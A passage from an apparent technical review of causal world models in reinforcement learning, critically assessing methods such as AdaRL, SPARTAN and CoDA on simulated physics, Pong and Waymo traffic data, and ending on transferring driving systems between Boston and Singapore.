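Lei and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of four particles joined by springs and by a force like the one between electric charges. The agent's action pushes the fourth particle. The researchers defined 18 possible changes. Eight confine a particle to a horizontal or vertical line, which changes the mechanism of one coordinate. Another eight each alter a spring or a mass, which changes the mechanisms of four of the eight coordinates. The last two alter the mass of the second particle, which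 changes the mechanisms of two coordinates.

The training data were 2,000 trajectories from each of six environments, the ordinary one and five altered ones. The model received random linear mixtures of the eight coordinates in one version of the experiment and images in the other. It was compared with two forms of a standard recurrent world model. One shared a single transition network across all six environments, and the other had a separate network for each.

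On new trajectories from the training environments, the shared model did worse than Variational Causal Dynamics because it had learned only average behaviour. The separate networks predicted about as well as Variational Causal Dynamics with mixed coordinates. With images, they did worse than both other models, perhaps because each had learned from only one environment's data.

The adaptation test confined the first particle to a horizontal line, a restriction absent from the training environments. With mixed coordinates, the causal model needed only a single trajectory to correctly single out the particle's vertical position as the latent variable that had changed. With so little data, both comparison models overfitted and made much larger errors. With images, the causal model also adapted from less data and kept most of its mechanisms. Three other changes, including one that affected four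 coordinates, gave the same pattern.

The experiment is good evidence for fast few-shot adaptation of predictions, but it doesn't show how much the causal graph contributed. The shared model updated its whole transition network, and the other comparison model trained a new one from random initial values, so neither made a small update. A fairer test of the graph would use the same separate networks and the same mask for changed mechanisms, but give every network all the variables as input. The environment also had no reward, and no agent planned in it, so the experiment doesn't test planning.

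The learned graph was only roughly right. With mixed coordinates, the model found 19 of the 26 true arrows and added 8 false ones. Its structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows by which it differs from the true graph, was therefore 15, compared with 26 for a graph with no arrows. The model did better at finding changed mechanisms in the training environments, missing none but wrongly marking five others as changed. With images, there was no simple way to match the latent variables to coordinates, so the graph's accuracy is unknown.

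All seven missing arrows came from the way the charge-like force weakens with distance, and Lei and colleagues suspect that this effect was too small to learn. Leaving out a weak influence does little harm in the original environment, but if a later change strengthens it, the adaptation step can't add the missing arrow.

### Estimating a number instead of refitting a network

Relearning whole mechanisms is wasteful if only a shared constant has changed, as on the waxed table. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, therefore summarise each environment by a short list of numbers, the change factor θ, and give each state variable a mechanism of the form

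next sᵢ = fᵢ(parents among the state variables and the action, parents within θ, noise)

The functions and the graph are the same in every environment, and only θ differs. One entry of θ can affect many state variables, as the table's friction did. Another part of θ describes how the state produces images, so the model, unlike Variational Causal Dynamics, allows for changes in appearance.

AdaRL also learns a policy whose inputs are θ and the entries of the current state that can affect future reward. In a new environment, the agent estimates θ from a few samples and applies the policy without training it further.

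Huang and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained the agent with five gravity values from 5 to 40 and five cart masses from 0.5 to 4.5. The table below shows scores averaged over 30 runs for agents that observed the true state and had 50 samples from the new environment.

| New environment | One fixed model, no adaptation | Change factor, no graph | Change factor and graph | Agent trained fully in the new environment |
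|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity 15 | 1,099 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity 55 | 205 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
| Mass 1.0 | 749 | 1,946 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Mass 5.5 | 371 | 875 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Both changed, within the training range | 365 | 1,157 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
| Both changed, outside the training range | 337 | 596 | 689 | 939 |

In every row, the change factor alone accounted for between 73% and 80% of the improvement over the fixed model. The graph accounted for the rest, which was statistically significant in every row but the first. This roughly agrees with the linear toy model, where a small update greatly reduced the data needed and the graph reduced it further.

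The scores depend on the policy as well as the world model, but the estimates of θ are direct evidence that the change factor captured the right quantity. When gravity changed, the estimate was close to a linear function of the true value. For cart mass, the relationship was monotonic but nonlinear.

As with the table's friction, the model can learn only about constants that varied during training. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to address this limit. Its agent, CSR, first re-estimates only the change factor. If the prediction error stays above its level at the end of the first task, the agent adds new state variables and trains the parts of the model that involve them. A penalty then removes variables and arrows that the current task doesn't need.

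CSR was tested on a sequence of four CartPole tasks with image observations and a maximum score of 500. The second task changed gravity and the cart's mass, the third introduced friction that varied along the track, and the fourth allowed new forces on the cart. CSR scored 500 on all four. On the three changed tasks, AdaRL scored 468, 410 and 408, and Dreamer, which has no causal graph, scored 398, 312 and 356. CSR needed 50,000 steps of experience for the first task, but 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 for the later ones.

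AdaRL also learns a causal graph, so the graph alone can't explain CSR's lead on the friction task. The lead probably comes from CSR's ability to add variables, which a dense model could also have. The graph did seem to help in Atari games with changing modes and difficulty levels, where CSR learned faster and scored higher with the graph than without it.

### Adding a causal module to an existing world model

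In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) try to add causal structure to an existing world model without redesigning it. They insert a module with a learned graph between the model's encoder and its transition network. They train the original model first, then the module, then the transition network again. Where possible, they train the module using the simulator's true state as a target, so their method gets much more help in finding the variables than Variational Causal Dynamics does.

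The graph connects latent variables within one time step. The transition network keeps its original form, so if it is dense, the module doesn't make it possible to relearn one mechanism separately.

Most of the tests also changed the state instead of a mechanism. Ding and colleagues shifted a variable such as an object's position, ran the simulator for one more step, and checked whether the model could pick out the resulting observation from a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies under gravity, adding the module raised the average success rate of eight world models from 12.4% to 23.7%. Across all four simulated domains, it improved 21 of 32 results and worsened 10.

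A simulated chemistry domain was the only one where the interventions could alter mechanisms. The average success rate there rose from 25.0% to 28.3%, but the best original model's rate fell from 52.6% to 35.9%. All eight models also became less accurate at ordinary predictions ten steps ahead.

The causal module may have contributed little to the gains. In a separate test on the gravity simulation, one model's success rate rose from 11.5% to 31.0% with the full method, but it reached 27.7% when the researchers bypassed the module. More than 80% of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the other changes to training. The main results list only 15.0% for the same model with the module, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on training settings.

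### Testing each arrow

A penalty on arrows requires a compromise, because a high penalty removes weak or rare influences and a low one keeps accidental correlations. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* uses a test for each arrow instead. To decide whether variable i influences variable j, the learner predicts j's next value twice, once from the whole state and the action, and once with variable i left out. It then calculates the conditional mutual information,

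average of log [ p(sⱼ′ | s, a) / p(sⱼ′ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

which measures how much variable i improves the prediction. If the result is at least as large as a chosen threshold, such as 0.01, the graph gets an arrow. Training a separate predictor for every pair of variables would be slow, so the method uses one network per predicted variable and blanks out different inputs.

The test averages over steps, so it can still miss rare influences. Suppose two pucks touch in one of every 1,000 steps, and in those steps information about the second puck raises the log-likelihood of the first puck's motion by 5. The average gain is 0.005, which is below the threshold, so the graph would have no arrow between the pucks even though they can hit each other.

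This happened in a simulation of a robot arm with three cubes and three irrelevant markers on a table. Of the arrows the method found, 98% were correct, but it missed 39% of the true ones. Many of the missed arrows were for cubes that could block the arm, because such blocking was rare. A version that used a penalty missed 54% and made more false discoveries, but it was better at ranking true arrows above false ones when the score didn't depend on a threshold.

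To find more of the rare influences, the agent that collected the training data was rewarded for reaching states where a dense model predicted better than the causal one, a sign that the causal graph was missing an arrow. This raised the share of true arrows found only slightly, from 59% with randomly chosen behaviours to 61%.

The tests in changed environments altered only irrelevant variables and left every mechanism the same, so they measured zero-shot robustness. In one simulation, ten objects changed colour according to a causal graph, and their positions had no effect on colour. For the test, the researchers drew the positions from a distribution about 100,000 times as wide as in training. With one of the graphs, the causal model predicted 97.3% of the colours correctly, the same as before, while the accuracy of a competing model that allowed only one parent per variable fell from 88.0%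 to 35.7%.

That is an extreme change. For the same graph, a dense model that passes messages between objects did about as well as the causal model when the positions were 10,000 times as spread out as in training. But in the robot simulation, the dense model's predictions became much worse when the markers moved only moderately outside their usual range, so removing irrelevant inputs can matter for realistic changes too.

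The method has no advantage if the true graph is dense. In the paper's example, five objects can push or block one another, and the learner correctly finds that every object influences every other.

### When the data determine the graph and the variables

If the agent already observes the right variables, data from one environment can be enough to find the graph. *Causal Dynamics Learning* proves that its test identifies the true arrows if the state is complete, variables don't influence each other within a time step, every variable influences its own next value, and the noise in each variable is independent. The proof also assumes faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel each other exactly.

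The state must be complete, because a hidden cause could otherwise make two variables look connected. It must also contain no redundant information. If it includes both a robot's joint angles and the position of its hand, the model can predict well when either one is missing, so the test could wrongly remove both.

Huang and colleagues prove a similar result that covers changed mechanisms. They treat the environment's number as an extra variable. If a state variable still depends on that number when its parents are held fixed, its mechanism must differ between environments. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents another method that can learn from one environment, but it also must start with the right variables.

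Finding the variables is harder. Suppose two identical pucks slide without touching, and each keeps 98% of its velocity at every step. An encoder could output the two velocities, or their sum and difference. The sum and difference also keep 98% of their values at every step, so both descriptions have equally sparse graphs and predict equally well. If the noise is normally distributed with the same variance for both pucks, no amount of data from this environment can show which description is right.

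Now someone puts a felt pad under the first puck, so that it keeps only 94% of its velocity. For an encoder that outputs the two velocities, one mechanism changes and the graph stays the same. For the other encoder, the new rules are

S′ = 0.96 × S − 0.02 × D

D′ = 0.96 × D − 0.02 × S

Both mechanisms have changed, and the graph needs two new arrows. A learner that penalises arrows and changed mechanisms would now prefer the separate velocities. With ten identical pucks, the learner would need nine such tables, each with a pad under a different puck. It could also find the right variables from collisions, but altered environments help even when objects rarely interact.

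In some cases, one environment is enough to find the variables as well. Yang and colleagues prove this for observations that preserve all the information about the state, provided the latent variables are independent given the previous state and the transition rules satisfy a technical condition. The two identical pucks must violate that condition, since both descriptions fit the data equally well. The proof recovers each variable only up to a possibly nonlinear change of scale, which doesn't affect the graph. Their proof for the change factor covers only linear dynamics.

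Ding and colleagues also prove that their module finds the true graph, but they assume that training against the simulator's state has already fixed the variables and that training reaches the best possible solution. Lei and colleagues don't prove that Variational Causal Dynamics finds the right variables. In their experiment with mixed coordinates, each true coordinate corresponded to a single latent variable in their model, while the standard recurrent model mixed the true coordinates.

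A handful of altered environments may not be enough for a strong guarantee. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on the error of an agent's value estimates in a new environment of the same general kind. Even with unlimited data from each training environment, the limit includes a term of at least

√(log(2n / δ) / (2(n − 1)))

where n is the number of training environments and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The error itself always lies between 0 and 1. With five environments and 95% confidence, this term is already 0.81, so the guarantee says very little. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 500 environments. AdaRL did much better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

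## What is gained when the causal graph can differ from moment to moment?

When two pucks rarely collide, a learner restricted to one global graph must either include the arrow between them, which then also applies while they are at opposite ends of the table, or leave it out and mispredict every collision. The graph learned in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* was missing such arrows for some of the cubes that could block the robot arm. A local graph includes the arrow only during contact.

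SPARTAN learns local graphs with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Lei and colleagues first posted it in 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. Other researchers use local graphs to recombine old training data, or to sort states into groups that each have their own graph.

### How a global graph fills up

Pitis and colleagues point out that a global graph needs an arrow wherever a collision is possible, however unlikely, so it quickly becomes dense. With ten pucks, the global graph has 100 arrows between pucks. While all the pucks slide freely, only ten remain, one from each puck to itself, and each colliding pair adds two. Pandaram and colleagues found that the graphs of simulated robots were also sparse only part of the time.

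A network that receives the positions of all ten pucks can learn that distant ones make no difference, so an unnecessary arrow in the graph isn't an error in itself. But the network has to learn this from data, and until it has, it may rely on accidental correlations.

*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* reports both kinds of failure among methods that learn global graphs. In a simulation with blocks, models that score candidate next states tended to miss influences that were necessary but infrequent. Models that predict the next state directly kept more accidental influences. The researchers then replaced the values of irrelevant variables with widely scattered random numbers and had the models predict 20 steps ahead. The model with fewer accidental arrows predicted about as well as before, but the other model's errors rose significantly.

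### Why attention is not a causal graph

A transformer seems well suited to local graphs because it recomputes the connections between its inputs at every step. It represents each object as a token, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, every token collects information from the others. Leaving out the layer's other operations, the rule is

new tokenᵢ = tokenᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × valueⱼ

where valueⱼ is a transformed copy of token j. The attention weights wᵢⱼ depend on the current tokens, and for each i they add up to 1. It is tempting to treat a large weight as an arrow and a small one as no arrow.

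Pitis and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next state, multiplied the attention matrices of its layers together, and drew an arrow in the causal graph wherever the result was above a threshold. The resulting graphs were useful in their experiments, but agents that had the true local graphs did clearly better.

Ordinary attention weights are never exactly zero, so somebody has to choose a threshold below which they are treated as zero. A weight also doesn't measure an effect. A weight of 0.01 on a value of 500 changes the result by 5, while a weight of 0.5 on a value of zero changes nothing. Weights are even harder to interpret when there are several layers, because by the second layer the red puck's token may already contain information about the blue one, and a token that attends to red then receives information about both pucks.

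Ordinary training also doesn't discourage a transformer from using redundant information. In the video game Pong, for example, each paddle follows the ball, so a model can use a paddle's height to help predict the ball's height, even though the paddle doesn't affect the ball until they touch.

Lei and colleagues argue that a threshold may be enough in simple environments where the model receives the true state, but not in more complex ones. In their version of Pong, a dense transformer's attention suggested that the score influences the ball.

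### How SPARTAN builds a graph at every step

SPARTAN starts with one token per object. For the simulated experiments, the researchers cut each object out of the image using the simulator's own outlines, and a separately trained encoder compressed each cut-out into 32 or 64 numbers.

The main change to the transformer is that attention becomes a yes-or-no decision. For every pair of tokens in every layer, the network computes a probability and draws a 0 or a 1. If the draw is 0, no information passes from the second token to the first in that layer. The probability depends on the current state of both objects because whether two pucks touch, for example, depends on where both are. A standard approximation lets gradients pass through the random draws during training.

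An arrow missing from every single layer can still exist in the network as a whole. Suppose that in layer 1 the red puck's token reads from the blue one, and in layer 2 the green puck's token reads from the red one. Information has then travelled from blue to green in two stages. SPARTAN keeps track of this with a path matrix,

Ā = (A₂ + I) × (A₁ + I)

for a network with two layers. A₁ and A₂ are the grids of draws, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source. I is the identity matrix, which accounts for each token also being carried forward unchanged. In the example, the product is

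| | From red | From blue | From green |
|---|---|---|---|
| To red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To green | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry counts the routes from one token to another. The 1 in the last row under "From blue" represents the indirect route, which neither A₁ nor A₂ contains alone. A zero means that the source contributed nothing to the prediction except by helping to decide which connections to open. The networks in the simulated experiments had three layers, so their path matrix has three factors.

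SPARTAN represents changed environments by adding an intervention token. Each training environment has its own token, which the network learns along with everything else, and each recording is labeled with the environment it came from. A connection from this token to an object means the object's mechanism differs from the ordinary one. If the change is a felt pad under the blue puck, the token should connect only to the blue puck.

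SPARTAN differs from Variational Causal Dynamics in two ways. First, it describes a change with a token, which is a list of numbers, instead of a new network, much as AdaRL does. Second, the token's connection to an object can depend on the state. If friction is high only in the middle of the field, the token needs to connect to the ball only while the ball is there. In principle, a token could also add a new arrow between two objects, because it can influence the attention between them in later layers.

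### Removing arrows without losing accuracy

A penalty on arrows needs a weight, and the right weight is hard to guess. Lei and colleagues avoid choosing one by setting a limit on the error instead:

minimise the expected sum of the entries of Ā, subject to average prediction error ≤ τ

They set τ to the error that a fully connected model achieves on the same data. In practice, training minimises

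(error − τ) + (sum of the entries of Ā) / λ

and adjusts λ as it goes. λ starts high, which makes arrows cheap, and it grows as long as the error is above τ. The network therefore learns to predict first, and the number of arrows rises. Once the error is below τ, λ shrinks and arrows become more expensive, so training removes the ones that contribute least. If it removes too many, the error exceeds τ again and λ recovers.

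This objective handles rare influences better than a penalty on a global graph does, because it penalizes the average number of arrows per time step. For the two pucks that touch in one of every 1,000 steps, an arrow brought an average gain of 0.005. If the penalty is 0.01 per arrow per step, a learner with a global graph does better without the arrow. A local arrow that appears only during contact adds an average penalty of 0.00001, far less than the gain, so the learner does better by keeping it. The learner still needs to see enough collisions to find out when the arrow should appear.

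### Results in two simulated worlds

The objects in Interventional Pong are two paddles, a ball and the score. The ball always influences both paddles because they follow it, but a paddle influences the ball only when they touch. The ball influences the score only when it crosses the left or right boundary. The second environment, CREATE, is a two-dimensional physics simulation in which three balls bounce off a wall and each other, climb a ladder and get shot out of a cannon.

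Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN with a dense transformer and a model that learns one global graph. The global model uses a separate masked network for each object, following the design of Variational Causal Dynamics and AdaRL.

| | SPARTAN | Dense transformer | Global graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: rollout error | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| CREATE: rollout error | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| Pong: structural Hamming distance | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
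| CREATE: structural Hamming distance | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Pong: change in error without non-causal objects | 24.5% | 1,140.2% | 22.2% |
| CREATE: change in error without non-causal objects | 28.6% | 138.2% | 73.6% |

SPARTAN's rollout error is 3% lower than the dense transformer's in Pong and 7% lower in CREATE. These differences are small, but the constraint required only equal accuracy, and the sparse graph didn't increase error. The global model did worse in both environments, but it isn't a transformer, so its graph may not be the only reason.

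The larger gain is in the graph's accuracy. SPARTAN's graph differs from the true one by between one and two arrows per step, compared with about six for the dense transformer. The researchers used the true graph to choose the threshold that gave the transformer its best possible score, so the comparison favours the transformer. Still, SPARTAN's 1.51 wrong arrows per step in Pong isn't negligible, because most steps have only two true arrows between different objects, leaving aside the intervention token.

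The last two rows test zero-shot robustness to the removal of irrelevant objects. For each object a model predicts, the researchers removed every object that wasn't one of the predicted object's true parents at that moment, and measured how much the prediction error changed in either direction. If a model had exactly the right arrows, its error wouldn't change. The dense transformer's error in Pong changed by more than eleven times its original size.

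That figure probably exaggerates the problem. A game of Pong always has the same four objects, so the dense transformer's training data included no scenes with one missing. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when a token disappears, its share goes to the others. A dense model trained on scenes with randomly deleted objects might have performed much better.

The global model was as robust as SPARTAN in Pong, even though its graph was much less accurate and its predictions were the worst of the three. Lei and colleagues' explanation is that the true graph in Pong hardly varies from step to step. In CREATE, where it varies more, the global model's error changed by 73.6% and SPARTAN's by 28.6%. This is the study's best evidence that a local graph makes a model more robust than a global one does, and it suggests that the advantage depends on how often objects start and stop interacting. Lei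 and colleagues also ran the removal test on recorded road traffic, where SPARTAN's error again changed least.

### Adapting from five recordings

For the adaptation test, each model received five trajectories from a changed environment, with no label identifying the environment. SPARTAN adapted only by searching for an intervention token that made its frozen network predict those trajectories well. The global model adapted in a similar way, while the dense transformer was fine-tuned.

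SPARTAN had the lowest error in every environment, including those with changes that were absent from training. In the environments from training, its predictions were often as accurate as if it had been given the environment's identity.

The test on familiar changes is easy in one respect, because a learner that already has a token for each training environment needs only to identify the right one. Pong had seven training environments: the ordinary game and six altered ones, in which, for example, the ball curved, the left paddle moved away from the ball, or gravity acted on the left side of the field. Choosing among seven takes 2.8 bits of information, so it isn't surprising that five trajectories were enough.

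The "unseen" environments were also fairly close to the training data:

| Environment | What was new |
|---|---|
| Pong, four versions | Two changes at once, such as curved flight and a left paddle that avoids the ball. In one version, the altered bounce applied on the left side only. |
| CREATE, three ladders | More ladders, with ordinary rules |
| CREATE, three ladders that carry balls down | More ladders, with a change seen in training |
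| CREATE, two bouncy walls and two cannons | More walls and cannons, with a change seen in training |

None of these contains a wholly new rule. In CREATE, only the number of objects was new. The ability to handle more objects is an achievement, but it comes from the transformer, which applies the same rules to any number of tokens, and the dense transformer has it too. The global model couldn't be tested here because its graph has a fixed number of objects.

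The comparison also confounds the effect of sparse attention with the effect of fitting fewer parameters. SPARTAN fitted one token, while the dense transformer could change every weight in a network with three wide layers. Such a network can easily overfit to five trajectories, whether or not its attention is sparse. In AdaRL's CartPole tests, a short change factor without a graph produced about three quarters of the improvement, so the token alone could plausibly account for much of SPARTAN's lead.

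A fairer test would also freeze the dense transformer and fit a token for it. This should have been easy, because the dense transformer seems to have been trained with intervention tokens. Lei and colleagues show a CREATE example in which it learned many spurious connections from interventions to objects. If the dense transformer still adapted worse than SPARTAN with a fitted token, the difference would come from the graph.

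The global model is a fairer comparison because it also fitted a token, but its predictions were already worse before the change. Its higher error afterwards may therefore reflect a weaker model rather than slower adaptation. Comparing each model's error with the error it would have if the environment were known would distinguish these explanations.

Nearly everything else about the test suits the argument for sparse causal models. The objects were already separated, so the encoder didn't have to find them, and each change in Pong altered the behaviour of a single object. Some changes in CREATE were broader, such as switching off gravity, which affects all three balls. A token can represent this as one change that connects to three objects, much like the constant for the waxed table. All the tests measured predictions, and no agent used those predictions to plan.

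Lei and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness. If a ball started to teleport, there might be no token that makes the frozen network predict it, while a fine-tuned network would learn the new behaviour given enough data. They suggest training on a much wider range of automatically generated changes so that the tokens cover more possibilities. They also don't prove that their method finds the true local graph when the objects differ from scene to scene.

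One could combine the approaches by fitting a token first and fine-tuning only if the error stays high. CSR similarly re-estimates its change factor before adding new variables.

### Making new data from old

A local graph can be useful even if the model that found it predicts badly. Pitis and colleagues use it for counterfactual data augmentation, or CoDA, which creates new training examples by exchanging parts of recorded ones. It works as follows:

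1. Take two recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Find the local graph of each, and divide the objects into groups with no arrows between them.
3. Choose a group that is separate in both transitions, and copy its state, action and next state from the second transition into the first.
4. Find the local graph of the result, and discard it if the group is no longer separate.

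The last step is necessary because the exchange might put two pucks in the same place. The red puck's recorded motion would then be wrong, since it should have hit something.

If the objects form m separate groups and the agent has n recordings, the recordings can be combined in nᵐ ways. With three pucks that stay apart, 1,000 recordings yield up to a billion transitions. These transitions show a dense network that the red puck slides the same way wherever the others are. They contain no new information about how any puck moves, so a model with the right local graph built in would gain nothing from them.

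The clearest test used a different version of Pong, and the agent learned only from a fixed set of recordings. The table gives the percentage of successful games, with one recombined transition for every real one.

| Recorded transitions | Real data only | With data from a learned world model | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 66.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 77.8% |
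| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 85.0% |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the data. An agent with 50,000 real transitions and CoDA did slightly better than one with 100,000 real transitions alone. CoDA also about doubled the agent's efficiency in a robotic pushing task and a task of sliding two pucks to targets. In both tasks, the researchers simply treated objects more than 10 centimetres apart as independent instead of learning the graph.

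In another experiment, with bouncing balls, Pitis and colleagues tested the value of the graph separately from the value of the predictions. When a transformer generated new transitions directly, the agent did poorly because the predictions were inaccurate, but when the same transformer only supplied the local graphs for CoDA, the agent learned considerably faster than without it.

All of these experiments kept the dynamics the same, so they show that a local graph reduces the data needed for learning, but not whether it helps after the dynamics change. The method could even do harm in that case. Pitis and colleagues describe two rooms, one of which has an icy floor. The condition of the floor never varies within a room, so it appears to have no effect on how things move. But combining a movement from the icy room with the floor of the other room produces a transition that could never happen.

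The same would be true of old and new recordings after someone waxed the puck table. But recombination could be very useful after a change to one mechanism. If someone added a felt pad to just the blue puck, an agent could combine ten new recordings of the blue puck with 10,000 old recordings of the other pucks to get 100,000 examples of the changed table. The agent would first have to know that the other pucks' mechanisms are unchanged.

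The later version, MoCoDA, replaces the copied pieces with a learned model. Pitis and colleagues first choose which combinations of parents the agent should see, then use a locally factored model to predict what follows, and finally train an agent on the results. The designer can therefore focus on situations that matter for a new task but are rare in the recordings, such as three pucks close together. This helps when the mix of states or the goal changes, but not when a mechanism changes, unless the model has already relearned that mechanism.

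### A limited set of graphs

SPARTAN determines each connection separately. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) instead has the model select from a set of whole graphs. An encoder turns the current situation into a list of numbers, and vector quantisation replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook. Each entry has its own causal graph, and the model learns the codebook, the graphs and the dynamics together. On the puck table, one entry might cover all states in which the pucks are apart and another those in which red and blue touch. Hwang and colleagues report that this makes reinforcement learning more robust. Their method needs the true state variables, whereas SPARTAN can work from images of objects.

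Choosing a whole graph at once lets the model pool data from similar situations, but the number of possible graphs grows quickly. Three pucks form three pairs, each touching or not, so there are at most eight contact patterns. Ten pucks form 45 pairs and could in principle have 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, patterns. Most will never occur, but even if no more than two pairs touch at once, 1,036 patterns remain, which is still a lot for a codebook. A codebook entry can cover several patterns by including all their arrows, but this makes its graph denser, which is the problem local graphs were supposed to solve. A model that decides on each pair separately needs only one rule for when two pucks interact.

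*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) builds on this method. Each codebook entry, which the paper calls a meta state, stores the probability that each possible arrow is present. The agent also chooses interventions to explore the graphs it doesn't yet know, and updates its world model with the results. A passive agent may rarely see two particular pucks touch, so it can't tell whether there should be an arrow between them when they do.

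An agent rewarded for curiosity can find the missing arrows in the causal graph only to the extent that it can bring about the situations that reveal them. The similar reward in *Causal Dynamics Learning* helped only slightly.

A mechanism can also change without changing which graph the agent chooses from its codebook. A felt pad on the blue puck alters how it slides but leaves every arrow in place, so the agent would choose the same entry as before and wrongly predict the puck's motion. It would have to relearn the blue puck's mechanism in every entry that has its own version of it. Magnets glued to two pucks would add an arrow between them when they aren't touching, so the agent would need a new entry or a new rule for choosing among the existing ones.

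In Feng (2025), *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, the agent uses interactions to choose its actions as well as to make predictions. One level of its policy chooses which interactions to bring about, and a lower level carries them out. In simulated robot tasks, this agent learned its policy from less data and generalised better than agents with other world models. The improvement may not come from better predictions, since the interactions also shape the policy.

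## What has been tested on road traffic and changed traffic rules?

Lei and colleagues give the example of driving on the other side of the road, but they mention only that the position of cars changes. Several other rules change too.

The table compares some driving rules in Boston and Singapore. The Singapore column mostly follows the traffic handbook in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of region-specific driving knowledge.

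| Situation | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Lane position | Keep right | Keep left |
| Overtaking | On the left | On the right |
| Turn that crosses oncoming traffic | Left turn | Right turn |
| Pulling out of a side road | Nearest traffic comes from the left | Nearest traffic comes from the right |
| Roundabout | Anticlockwise, yield to the left | Clockwise, yield to the right |
| Turning at a red light | Allowed after stopping, unless a sign forbids it | Allowed after stopping, only where a sign permits it |
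| Speed signs | Miles per hour | Kilometres per hour |
| Red light, going straight | Stop | Stop |
| Minor road meets major road | Minor road yields | Minor road yields |
| Car ahead brakes | Brake | Brake |

Seven of the ten rules change, so the change is hardly sparse. But the first five only swap left and right, so they stay the same if we write them in terms of the kerb. A model that stores the kerb side as a constant has to relearn only that value for all five, much like the friction of the waxed table. The rule for turning at a red light is different because its default is reversed as well as its direction.

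As with friction, a model can learn such a constant only if it varies in the training data, and in Boston it never does. But if the map gives the legal direction of every lane, the model's input includes the driving side, and a model that has learned to follow lane directions may not need to relearn anything for those five rules.

### Deleting the road users that don't matter

The best-known causal test on real traffic does not change the traffic rules. In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues asked people to watch 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the self-driving car. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, because the researchers wanted to be confident that the rest were irrelevant.

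On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant, and these were 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

The researchers then deleted the irrelevant road users and had several forecasting models predict the car's path again. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The error in a typical scene changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

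These percentages count forecasts that improved as well as those that got worse. The deletions made forecasts unstable more than they made them less accurate on average. For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the forecast improved in 43% of scenes.

On average across models, deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 metres, almost as much as deleting all the relevant ones (0.145 metres). But there were far more irrelevant ones, and when the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres. So the models did distinguish between the two groups, but not sharply enough. Nearly empty roads may also be rare in the training data, in which case part of the effect comes from the unfamiliar scene.

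Training on more data made the models less sensitive, and so did randomly deleting parked cars and other stationary road users during training. Neither method requires a causal graph. For one version of MultiPath++, the deletions reduced the change from 25.1% to 22.3% and also made its ordinary forecasts more accurate.

The labels are a matter of judgement, and 24% of the road users labelled relevant were marked by only one of the five people. The instructions also left out chains of influence. If the car is behind a queue of five vehicles, only the one directly in front needs a label. This fits the definition of an arrow over a single short time step, but these models forecast up to eight seconds at once, which is long enough for braking at the head of the queue to affect the car. A good forecaster might therefore reasonably use vehicles that the labels treat as irrelevant.

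### SPARTAN on the same recordings

For the Waymo data, Lei and colleagues took MTR, a transformer designed for traffic forecasting, and replaced all its attention layers with SPARTAN's sparse ones. A scene contains about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines, and the numbers vary, so they again could not use the global model.

SPARTAN's forecast error was 0.52, against 0.51 for the dense original, so sparsity barely reduced accuracy. Its graphs were closer to the human labels, with a structural Hamming distance of 6.84 compared with 10.6. Neither distance is small relative to the labels, which contain only six or seven arrows per scene if 13% of 50 vehicles are relevant. Lei and colleagues treat the labels as subjective and use them only as a rough check that the learned arrows are meaningful.

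Removing the irrelevant road users changed the dense model's error by 32.8% and SPARTAN's by well under 22%, the level that Roelofs and colleagues had reached by deleting road users during training. SPARTAN was also more robust than a version of MTR in which each element of the scene attends only to its nearest neighbours. Distance is a poor guide to relevance here, because a car far ahead in the same lane can matter more than a close one in the opposite lane.

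This is good evidence that learned sparsity makes a forecaster more robust to irrelevant vehicles, but weaker evidence that sparsity works better than random deletion, because the 22% figure comes from a different model.

Removing an irrelevant vehicle doesn't change any traffic rules. The Waymo scenes are recordings, so Lei and colleagues couldn't change the rules in them. They tested adaptation only in Pong and CREATE, and never tested their own example of driving on the other side of the road. The Waymo models also aren't world models in the full sense, because they forecast what a driver will do without taking the car's planned action as an input.

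### From Boston to Singapore

Other researchers have transferred driving systems from one country to another, mostly using recordings from Boston and Singapore. These systems don't learn causal graphs, so the results show how large the problem is and which other methods solve it, but not whether a causal graph would help.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan driving benchmark, evaluates a planner trained only in Las Vegas. The planner's score in simulated driving among reactive traffic fell by 41.5% in other cities. It did worst in Singapore, which the paper attributes to left-hand traffic.

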